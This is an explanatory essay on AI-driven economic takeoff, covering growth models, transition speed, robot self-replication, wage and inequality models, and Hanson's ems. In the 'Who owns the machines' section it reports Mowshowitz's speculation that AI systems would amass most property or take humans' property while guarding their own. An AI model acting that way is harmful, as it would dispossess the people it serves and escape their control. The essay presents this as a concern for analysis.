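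There is no record of a whole economy automating that fast. The pace of automation stayed near 2 per cent a year as computers and the internet spread, although these were also general-purpose technologies. Jones uses this record to argue that even great inventions may have done no more than keep growth at 2 per cent. In the software industry, where AI has been most useful, the automation rate has risen substantially and is now above 4 per cent a year. This is evidence that the pace can change, but writing software, unlike rewiring a building, happens entirely on a computer.

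The same reasoning applies to the model by Davidson and his coauthors. They calculate what would follow if machines did all software research, whereas Jones and Tonetti calculate how long it takes machines to do everything. Both models end in a singularity if machines do every essential task.

Even if some tasks are never automated, Jones and Tonetti's model allows a lot of growth. If machines did 97 per cent of tasks with unlimited productivity, income per person would rise about 18-fold, somewhat more than average world income rose between 1820 and 2020. Growth would then fall to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people themselves become more productive. Machines would take about 110 years to go from 81 to 97 per cent of tasks at the historical pace of automation, but nine years if the share of tasks left to people shrank at 20 per cent a year.

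## How fast and how abrupt would a transition to an AI economy be?

People who argue about AI "takeoff" often confuse the growth rate of the new era, the length of the transition, and how early the transition shows in world totals. An economy with machine workers might end up doubling every 18 months, as in Hanson's model, whether the transition took five years or fifty. There could be ten years' warning in the figures for world product, or almost none.

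### A small sector that grows quickly

Suppose that machine workers, and the factories and offices they run, produce 1 per cent of world output. This new sector grows 45 per cent a year, the rate in Hanson's model, and everything else grows 3 per cent, with both rates compounding continuously. The new sector then gains on the rest by 42 per cent a year. It starts at 1/99 of the size of the rest and catches up after

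ln 99 / 0.42 = 10.9 years

At any moment, the whole economy grows at 3 per cent plus 42 per cent times the new sector's share.

| Year | New sector's share | Total growth | World output (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.4% | 100 |
| 4 | 5% | 5.2% | 118 |
| 6 | 11% | 7.7% | 133 |
| 8 | 23% | 12.5% | 162 |
| 10 | 40% | 19.9% | 224 |
| 11 | 51% | 24.3% | 279 |
| 14 | 78% | 35.9% | 695 |
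| 16 | 89% | 40.5% | 1,499 |

The new sector takes ten and a half years to grow from a tenth of the economy to nine-tenths. For the first four years, total growth stays at about 5 per cent or less, a rate the world economy also reached in the 1960s without entering a new era. If the new sector began at 0.1 per cent of output, it would reach half of the economy five and a half years later than it does here, with almost no visible effect during the extra years. The climb from a tenth to nine-tenths would still take ten and a half years.

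This example assumes that the new sector's products can replace everything else. Hanson's CES formula for combining two growth modes relaxes that assumption. The ratio of spending on the new sector to spending on the rest then grows at 42 per cent times the CES power, so a power of 0.5 doubles the length of the transition. In each row below, the new sector starts at 1 per cent of spending.

| CES power | Elasticity of substitution | Years until half of spending | Total growth in year 11 |
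|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 11 | 24.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22 | 6.9% |
| 0.094 (Hanson's fit for industry) | 1.1 | 116 | 3.6% |
| −1 | 0.5 | never | 3.0% |

With a power of −1, the new sector's prices fall faster than its output rises, so its share of spending shrinks even though its output grows 45 per cent a year. The slow sector is then a weak link, and total growth hardly changes unless machines take over that sector's work too.

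### One project or the whole world

In late 2008, Hanson debated how abrupt a transition would be with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both thought machine intelligence could transform the world very quickly, but they disagreed about whether the whole economy would speed up together or one AI project would leave everyone else behind.

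In a later post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson observes that each past transition took less time than one doubling of the economy in the era before it. World output now doubles every 15 to 24 years, so by that rule the next transition should take two decades at most. In his fitted model, the transition to farming took about 1 per cent of the hunting era's doubling time, and the transition to industry took about half of the farming era's. For an economy that doubles every 20 years, those fractions give a range from under three months to more than nine years.

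Hanson also expected the gains to spread. Farming and industry began in a few places, but neighbours copied the methods and traded with the pioneers. He expected the same of AI because he thought intelligence consists of many small tools and pieces of knowledge. Thousands of firms develop these, then sell them, license them or fail to keep them secret. A single project could pull ahead of the rest of the world only by improving faster than all its suppliers, customers and rivals combined.

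Yudkowsky thought past eras were the wrong comparison because human brains of much the same design ran the economy in all of them. People improved their tools and science but could not redesign their brains, whereas an AI that does AI research would improve the thing that makes the improvements. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where gradual work produced a sudden change. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite. As long as each fission caused slightly less than one further fission on average, the reaction died out. Once the number was slightly above one, the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky also pointed out that human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains in design, so a modest change in design can make an enormous difference to ability.

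Since 2008 AI has advanced through huge spending on chips and electricity by several rival companies, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a breakthrough by a small, isolated team. But the loop Yudkowsky described, in which AI improves AI, is forming inside those companies. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the companies' researchers have largely stopped writing their own code. How far one company could pull ahead depends partly on how long each cycle of the loop takes.

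A company has to design, train and test a new AI system before that system can help to build its successor. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) objects that most models of automated research treat progress as continuous, as if every improvement helped with the next one immediately.

Suppose each turn of the loop doubles a system's ability. If the turns take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and keep halving, infinitely many fit into 24 months and ability becomes infinite, which is a singularity. If no turn can take less than a month, the halving stops after four turns and ability then doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year. Ord proves that with any minimum turn time, no gain per turn, however large, can produce a singularity.

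Ord expects progress in an explosion to start at its human pace, speed up as AI shortens the time each generation takes, settle at a much faster steady rate, and finally level off. His paper is a mathematical analysis with no dates or economic data, and its result depends above all on how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would matter to the race between companies, because a rival three months behind would be missing progress that used to take two and a half years.

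### Christiano's test

AI systems can become far more capable before world output changes, so abruptness in the economy needs its own measure. Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days), but AI Impacts notes that it is generally unclear when such a takeoff has occurred. Christiano proposed a test that uses only world output. A transition counts as gradual if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

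In the small-sector example, world output doubles between about year 7 and year 11. It never doubles within one year, because even the new sector takes 18 months to double. So the test distinguishes a gradual transition from an abrupt one only when the new sector doubles in less than a year.

A transition counts as gradual if world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and as abrupt otherwise. If the new sector triples every year while the rest of the economy grows 3 per cent, the first one-year doubling begins when the two are about the same size, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains. Four years earlier the new sector was only about an eightieth of that size, so world output has already more than doubled in those four years, and the transition is gradual. If the new sector quadruples every year, world output grows only about 1.7-fold in the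 four years before the first one-year doubling, and the transition is abrupt. The border lies at growth of about 3.2-fold a year, a doubling time of seven months.

Technological progress is equally smooth in both cases, so "abrupt" here describes only the output figures. The test also doesn't measure power. A government or company could gain a decisive military advantage from AI while the AI sector was still a few per cent of world output. Christiano has put the chance of an abrupt transition, by his own definition, at about 30 per cent.

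The test can be scaled to fit the past by asking whether output doubled over some period before it first doubled in a quarter of that time. AI Impacts looked for precedents and discusses the years between 10,000 and 4000 BC. In Roodman's figures, farming looks abrupt because world product barely grew for 5,000 years and then began to double about every 950 years, though those ancient figures are doubtful. Industry looks gradual because growth sped up over several centuries.

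### Simulated transitions

Davidson's influential 2023 simulation of an AI transition is based on effective compute, the amount of computing used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He then simulated how quickly investment and research would close that gap, with AI doing more and more of the research. The median time was three years. This result depends heavily on his guess of 10,000, for which there was little evidence. It also measures what AI can do, and economic output could take longer to change.

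Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model that extends this approach to the whole economy. Anyone can run a version of it online. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model assumes a single planner who knows how AI will develop and chooses how much the world invests.

According to *GATE* (2025), the speed of automation depends mainly on the "FLOP gap", the ratio between the effective compute needed for full automation and the amount at which further automation begins. Between those points, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. If the gap is a factor of 10^5, each tenfold increase automates a fifth of the tasks not yet automated at the start of the gap. If it is 10^10, each automates a tenth.

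In the default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), economic growth rises over roughly a decade from its recent average of 3 per cent a year to between 2 and 20 times that rate. It can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks, and 30 per cent when AI can do 50 to 70 per cent. Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth: companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers find no other work. With all three, growth is still 12 per cent a year when 40 per cent of tasks are automated.

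These results depend on how strongly the remaining human tasks limit total output. GATE's default corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, twice the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. By their formula, if displaced workers stay idle, unlimited productivity in 30 per cent of tasks raises output by 73 per cent with GATE's value and by 17 per cent with theirs. Potlogea and Ho found that stronger bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration, but GATE's higher elasticity helps to explain why it reaches high growth so early.

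GATE predicted investment of about 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world product and more than fifty times what the world was actually spending. It also forecast world growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They take the gap in investment as some evidence that the world invests too little, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. An error in the model seems the more likely explanation, because GATE assumes that software can do physical work without robots. The model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which biases its growth rates downward. Epoch AI itself warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern.

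A model that separates physical from cognitive work can give a much slower transition. In the numerical example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), computing grows 20 per cent a year and physical tasks need ten million times as much computing as cognitive ones. Machines can do the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. If computing tripled every year instead, those times would fall to about 2 and 17 years. The order is therefore more robust than the dates, as long as physical work really does need that much more computing.

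RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a world where AI agents work autonomously with one where AI only assists people. Across many simulations with different assumptions, autonomous agents add an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth, with a median of 2.6. The most important inputs are how much computing an agent needs and what share of economic output is invested in computing. Estimates that assume ordinary adoption are far lower. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) compares GATE's 30 per cent with OECD economists' estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 per cent and the European Central Bank's estimate of 0.29 per cent.

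### Factories that build factories

None of these simulations models in detail how quickly an economy could physically copy itself. Binder estimated this from input-output tables, which are US government records of what each industry buys from the others. He assumed that AI and robots do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. Steel mills need ore and electricity, power stations need steel and machinery, and machinery needs electronics. These requirements and the rate at which equipment wears out determine the fastest possible growth if the economy reinvests everything.

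*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, part of a longer series behind Binder's essay, gives a maximum growth rate of 56 per cent a year (doubling in 15 months) if factories keep their present hours, and 79 per cent (11 months) if they run almost around the clock. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time at present hours would be just over two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. In a 2025 study of an "industrial explosion" for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure, estimating that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year.

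The robots themselves would pay off much sooner. At 30 dollars an hour, a robot that works almost continuously does 260,000 dollars' worth of work a year, so one that costs 30,000 dollars pays for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a price of 100,000 dollars and finds a payback time of under six months. But robots can multiply only as fast as the mines, power stations and machine shops that supply them, so the doubling time of the whole system is a better guide to how fast the economy could grow.

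Today's economy also has the wrong mix of production for such growth, with many restaurants and few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* simulates the changeover, using energy production as the measure of size. With realistic saving and building times, energy output first doubles after four to five years, and the second doubling takes about half as long. The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little because growth compounds, as in the small-sector example. In a simpler version, investing 13 per cent of output in a self-copying sector doubles the economy in about five years, and investing 0.1 per cent doubles it in about twelve.

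These figures count from the day when machines can do every task. Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks would matter little. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do enough of that work for production to grow up to twentyfold. This holds only if those workers can do the remaining task well.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, across all types of robot. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, now limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times current output. At three years per doubling, humanoid production would take about 25 years to grow from today's low base to 5 million a year. Binder's simulation reaches 20 million robots in about four years, which would require investors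 to build factories for robots and their parts much faster than they do now.

### Why electricity and computers spread slowly

Earlier inventions suggest that the transition could take decades. Edison opened his first American power station in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. By 1920 they supplied about half. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the way factories were built. A steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so replacing it with one big motor saved little. The large savings came from giving each machine its own motor and laying out the building around the flow of work, which usually required a new factory. Computers followed a similar course. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American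 productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

The small-sector formula lets us compare the example with the spread of electric motors. They went from 5 to 50 per cent of factory power in 20 years, so they gained on other sources by about 15 per cent a year. That is roughly a third of the 42 per cent in the example. At that pace, a new sector would take 31 years to grow from 1 per cent of the economy to half.

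In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow the older pattern. After a better AI model is built, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations, laws and habits have to change. Each step limits how fast AI can spread, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Organisations also learn much of what they need from experience with real customers, which more computing power can't speed up much. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, even if AI abilities improve quickly.

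Binder replies that AI able to do everything a worker does would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like a new machine, because it could adapt to existing workplaces. He adds that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. He thinks slow adoption would delay explosive growth by only a few years.

The speed of the transition depends heavily on whether the new sector has to work through existing organisations. A hospital that adopts AI must change its rules, train its staff and satisfy its regulator. A robot factory that sells to other robot factories has no old workforce to retrain and can use a layout designed for machines from the start. David's explanation suggests fast growth there, since electricity brought gains where people built from scratch. The factory would still need land, permits and a power connection from the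 old economy. Binder thinks that governments would compete to provide them, because a country that refused would soon fall behind. Hospitals, schools and courts look more like the cases that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Physical output could therefore speed up well before most services do.

### Could the economy double in weeks?

All of these estimates for an automated economy imply far slower growth than Hanson's projected doubling time of 2.3 weeks. At that speed, a large factory would be out of date before it opened. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in an exceptionally fast 168 days, but an economy that doubles every 16 days would grow more than a thousandfold in that time. Such an economy would have to consist of things machines can build in days.

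Energy sets another limit. A solar panel that takes 100 units of energy to make and delivers 10 units a day repays its energy in ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than its supply of panels. With present technology, the solar power system of an electrified economy takes about 1.6 years to repay the energy that goes into it, directly and through its suppliers. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* examines how far engineers could shorten this time. Binder's design uses panels thin enough to roll out like the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over fields, with batteries made mainly from iron ore, and everything lasts one year. When the factories and the time to build them are included, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month, depending on storage and distance.

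That limit applies only to energy, so the rest of the economy could grow more slowly. With present technology, making energy free would only shorten the economy's doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Chips, robots and vehicles have much longer supply chains, and Binder accepts that they might hold growth back more than energy does. His design also relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale and a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

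Living things show that rapid copying is physically possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions duckweed, a floating plant that can double in under two days, and a bacterium that reportedly doubles in less than ten minutes. An industrial economy, however, also has to build chips and send power over long distances. Davidson and Hadshar think that very small machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, but these would need technology that does not exist yet. A doubling time of weeks is therefore conceivable after many further advances, but about a year is a much better supported estimate for the first fully automated economy.

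Such growth could not last long on Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. If energy use grows in step with output, that allows between 11 and 12 doublings, which would take more than a decade at one doubling a year and about six months at one every 16 days.

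## How would work, incomes and social life change?

Faster growth in world product does not necessarily improve most people's lives. Farmers probably ate worse than the foragers they replaced, and British workers' wages took about sixty years to catch up with their output.

### Living standards in past transitions

Some of the best evidence on early farmers comes from Dickson Mounds, a burial site in Illinois where people took up intensive maize farming around 1150. George Armelagos and his colleagues compared skeletons from before and after this change. Defects in tooth enamel, which form when a child is ill or malnourished, became nearly 50 per cent more common. Signs of anaemia became four times as common, and signs of bone infection three times as common. Life expectancy at birth seemed to fall from about 26 years to 19.

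The fall in life expectancy is the weakest of these findings. When people start having more children, more of the dead are young, so the average age in a cemetery falls even if life is no more dangerous than before. Damaged bones can mislead too, because only people who survive an illness for a while carry its marks. James Wood and his colleagues raised both problems in 1992. Neither problem does much to explain why farmers were about six inches shorter than foragers. Evidence from living people also suggests that farming was harder. In 2019, Mark Dyble and his colleagues found that Agta people in the Philippines who had moved from foraging into farm work worked about ten hours a week longer.

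Early industrial Britain is a milder case. Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 per cent. He called this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose 90 per cent and real wages rose 123 per cent.

Historians dispute how long the pause lasted and whether it happened. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson calculated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein, using better price data and allowing for unemployment, found a rise of less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark has since argued for earlier and larger gains than Feinstein's. They disagree largely about what workers paid for rent, bread and clothing. Men's heights, which can be measured without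 a price index, fell for those born between about the 1820s and the 1850s. That supports Feinstein, although filthy, crowded cities could also have stunted the children of better-paid parents.

In Allen's explanation, new machinery raised the demand for capital, so profits grew at the expense of wages. Factory owners saved much of their profit and built more factories. Wages began to rise quickly once there was enough capital for each worker. In some recent models of AI, wages similarly depend on whether the supply of capital keeps up with the demand created by new machines.

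### Values in each era

Hanson thinks that each era has changed what people value as well as what they earn. Foragers lived in small mobile bands, settled problems by talking, and joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate. Farming required people to work steadily, defend land, marry for life and obey superiors. These demands went against habits formed over the much longer foraging era, so farming societies enforced them with religion, honour and fear of disapproval. Hanson thinks these pressures affect rich people less, so as industry made people richer, they drifted back towards forager attitudes, valuing equality, sexual freedom, art and talk. But at work they accepted more ranking and more orders than foragers would have.

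To test this, Hanson asked three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, then to score each change as a move towards forager or farmer ways. In his 2026 blog post *Staying Like Foragers*, he reports that 89 per cent of the changes they could classify in the past century went towards forager ways. The share was 59 to 65 per cent in the two centuries before that and 37 per cent between 1400 and 1726.

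This is a rough test, since the same models chose the changes and scored them. It also can't distinguish Hanson's theory from simpler ones. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, whom he credits, argue that people who feel secure become more tolerant and care more about self-expression. Their theory predicts much the same trend without referring to foragers. Hanson's version differs in forecasting that values would turn back if people became poor again. In *Forage vs Farm Future* (2010), he predicted that growing wealth would reduce war and cruelty for a time, but that farmer-like self-control and self-sacrifice would better suit the competitive, low-paid workers of the next era.

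### The Age of Em

Hanson described those workers in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain in fine detail, model each type of brain cell, and run the whole model on a computer. He calls the result an em, short for emulation. It thinks and talks as the original person would, and anyone with a spare computer can copy it.

Most of the economics follows from the copying. Suppose that the computer, power and cooling for one em cost 1 dollar an hour, and that an em lawyer earns 20. Somebody makes another copy and gains 19 dollars an hour, others do the same, and soon there are so many em lawyers that the wage is barely above 1 dollar. Malthus's farmers took generations to use up a better harvest, but ems can multiply within hours. Wages therefore stay near subsistence, which for an em means the cost of its hardware, even though the economy doubles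 about every month. (Hanson takes that speed from his growth modes.)

Employers would copy the best workers, so Hanson expects most ems (software emulations of human brains) to descend from fewer than a thousand people. A typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, work for most of its waking hours and spend its leisure in virtual surroundings that cost almost nothing. Many would be short-lived copies made for one task. The era might last only a year or two of calendar time, though a fast em would experience it as a thousand years or more.

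Ordinary humans can't compete for work in this economy and have to live on what they own. At the start they own nearly everything, and Hanson expects their investments to grow about as fast as the economy. If the economy doubled every month, a 10,000 dollar investment would grow to about 41 million dollars in a year, but people without assets would have nothing to live on.

The argument about copying applies to today's AI as well as to ems. Companies already run huge numbers of copies of a few AI models, and competition should push the price of their work towards the cost of running them. But the social life in the book depends on ems being people. An em earns a wage, joins a clan of its own copies, and may be religious. Nobody pays today's AI systems, so the low "wage" is a low price for computing, and the owners of the machines collect the income.

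Emulation would also make the change more sudden than today's AI would. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson argued that once ems were cheap enough for their first uses, they would be cheap enough for everything. Today's AI writes software well but cannot rewire a house, so it would replace workers one trade at a time. But emulation remains distant. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

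Many critics said that ordinary AI would arrive before ems. Hanson answered that the AI researchers he had asked thought AI had covered only a small part of the distance to human ability in twenty years, which implied that centuries remained. That estimate looks much less plausible now that AI writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in 2016 that people would soon edit ems into something much less human. Hanson thinks nobody will understand brains well enough to make more than small adjustments during such a short era. His colleague Bryan Caplan thought that owners would choose the most docile ems and in effect keep them as slaves. Hanson argues that slavery makes little economic difference where free workers earn barely more than they need to live on, but this answers an economic objection better than a moral one.

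### When wages rise and when they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) also models how pay would change, but without assuming copied minds. It considers a transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do every task that people do. Tasks in the model differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing gets cheaper, machines can do more of the tasks, and on those tasks a unit of capital does as much as one worker. The tasks are complements, so output needs all of them.

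The table applies their formula to an economy with four machines per worker, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and units chosen so that a worker without machines produces 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
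| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first automation raises wages, because underused machines take over tasks and make the remaining human work more valuable. Later, workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks and their pay falls. With four machines per worker, labour is no scarcer than machinery once 80 per cent of tasks are automated, so a worker earns the same as a machine. Wages have collapsed by then, even though people still do a fifth of the tasks.

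More machines can bring wages back up as long as some tasks still need people. If the economy with 80 per cent automation had 16 machines per worker instead of four, the wage would be 6.25. With full automation, the wage is 1 however many machines there are.

Korinek and Suh simulated four futures, all starting from labour's present share of about two-thirds of income:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
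|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year | grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

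The 5- and 20-year figures come from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In the model, the collapse cuts the wage from about 1.4 to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds, while output goes on to grow 18 per cent a year. The bout of automation looks most like Engels' pause but ends much sooner.

If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on how fast machines take over the others. With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, wages grow at twice the pace of automation as long as machines take over no more than 9 per cent of the remaining tasks a year. Above that, investors can't build machines fast enough and wage growth slows. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse. Automating a fifth of the remaining tasks a year, which would bring 30 per cent growth in Jones and Tonetti's model, is above this limit. The exact limits depend on assumptions about saving and the return on capital,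 so they are much less certain than the pattern of wages rising and then falling.

Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input that earns 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour is no longer scarce by year 25. Automating research has the opposite effect, because better technology raises the value of everything, including human work. Korinek and Suh did not combine the two effects in one model, so they can't say which is stronger.

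In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do all work with enough computing, and that computing grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which doesn't need to expand. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but nobody pays them more than it would cost to replace them with computing. Wages stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls to zero.

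Restrepo puts the world's present computing power at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at between 10^15 and 10^18. Eight billion brains would therefore have between 8,000 and 8 million times the computing power of today's computers. If computing power doubled every year, computers would overtake human brains in 13 to 23 years, and labour's share of income could still be as high as half then.

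Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and be better off. Some individuals can still lose a great deal, especially if AI abilities arrive in jumps and whole skills suddenly lose their value.

This result differs from the collapse in wages that Korinek and Suh found because Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that has no computing at all. In the table above, the wage with full automation is 1, the same as with no automation and well under half the wage at 60 per cent. Workers today are somewhere in the middle of that table. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in a published discussion of Restrepo's chapter, object that a move from today's partial automation to full automation need not benefit workers. They add that scarce inputs such as rare earth minerals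 may still limit growth. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other inputs are scarce, because a zone without AI would have to compete for them, but he expects AI to expand the supply of inputs such as land and energy.

Thompson and colleagues also think the transition could be slow, because some tasks need enormous amounts of computing. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI scored 16 per cent and people averaged 62 per cent, though AI systems have since passed the human average. Their evidence on costs is stronger. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

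### Who owns the machines

In these models, wages and labour's share don't depend on who owns the machines, but each household's income depends heavily on it. Suppose ten people in the economy in the first table have 40 machines between them, and automation rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If they own the machines equally, each person's income rises from 4 to 5. If one person owns them all, the owner's income rises from 17 to 41, while the income of each of the other nine falls from 2.56 to 1.

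Actual ownership is closer to the unequal case. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel report that the richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1 per cent. Property makes up about half of this poorer group's wealth, and it is typically their own homes, which are not used to build robots. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63. Trammell and Patel think it could settle at around 0.95 under full automation, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

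Trammell and Patel expect wealth inequality to keep rising, because rich people save more and get better returns. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that this has always made wealth more concentrated. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when more machines lowered the return on capital and raised wages, but will be right once machines can replace workers. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine foreign machinery with their own underused labour.

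Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share reaches zero only in extreme cases, where either machines replace people perfectly in everything or the return on capital never falls to the level at which people stop saving. Fast progress makes the second case less likely because last year's machines become obsolete and investors need a higher return to cover the loss. Capital's share might rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop there.

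In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts that humans would still own the machines. If AI systems could hold property, those that aimed to get rich would end up with most of it. If they could not, they might ignore human ownership altogether. Hanson argued that ems would respect human property because they would rely on the same courts and banks. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to protect their own property while taking ours, as powerful groups have often done to rich but weak minorities. Given that history, Hanson's reassurance seems weak for an era in which humans contribute almost nothing to the economy.

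### Sharing the gains

A decent minimum income would be much easier to provide than equality. If world product rose tenfold, a tenth of it would give everyone today's average income. Mowshowitz thinks that would be enough and doesn't mind if others own galaxies. Trammell and Patel worry about the concentration of power as well as income. They propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, heavier taxes on large inheritances, and easier ways for small savers to invest in fast-growing private companies. The capital tax would need international agreement, because robot factories could move to wherever taxes were lowest.

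Albrecht objects that a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as machines complement them. Korinek and Suh's formula supports him. At 80 per cent automation, cutting the stock of machines from 16 to 4 per worker lowers the wage from 6.25 to 1. With full automation, such a cut would no longer affect wages, so the best time for a capital tax depends on how far automation has gone.

Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Korinek and Suh consider limiting automation, perhaps by reserving jobs such as judge and priest for people. In their model, this keeps wages growing, but output eventually becomes a tiny fraction of what full automation would have produced. Money would not replace everything people get from work. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists daily structure, status, friendships and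 bargaining power among the things that would need a substitute.

Hanson proposes that people buy insurance in advance. A fund would split each of its shares into two parts. Workers would buy the part that pays out only if robots suddenly take most jobs, for example if the proportion of people in the labour force drops from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within ten years. Investors who think this unlikely would buy the other part at a discount and earn a higher return if it doesn't happen. Hanson estimates that insuring a 30,000-dollar wage against a yearly risk of 1 per cent would cost about 300 dollars a year.

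That premium covers only one year's wage, and a worker would need to replace many years' wages. If investments returned 30 per cent a year afterwards, a payout of 100,000 dollars could replace the wage permanently, for a premium of about 1,000 dollars. But Hanson would fill the fund with ordinary shares, bonds and property, and Trammell and Patel expect the largest gains to go to private companies that such funds don't hold.

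## Do current figures show a new era beginning?

Anyone deciding when to tax capital, or whether to buy Hanson's insurance, needs to know whether the new era has already begun. World product is a poor early indicator because a small sector barely affects it. Better evidence would come from the growth of the AI sector and from the changes within the economy that models predict will occur before total growth accelerates.

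### World and US growth

World growth shows no sign of a new era. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts of 3.1 per cent for 2026 and 3.4 per cent for 2027, after 3.5 per cent in 2025. Hanson's fitted model implied 5.7 per cent for 2026. A war in the Middle East, which has kept oil above 100 dollars a barrel, hides some of AI's contribution to growth. But the fund has raised its 2026 forecast by only 0.1 percentage points since July, citing AI investment as the main reason.

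Individual countries have moved much more. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) reports a 10.7 per cent growth forecast for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. At that rate its economy would double in under seven years. A new era might well start in a few places like Taiwan, but its boom will last only as long as investors elsewhere keep buying its chips.

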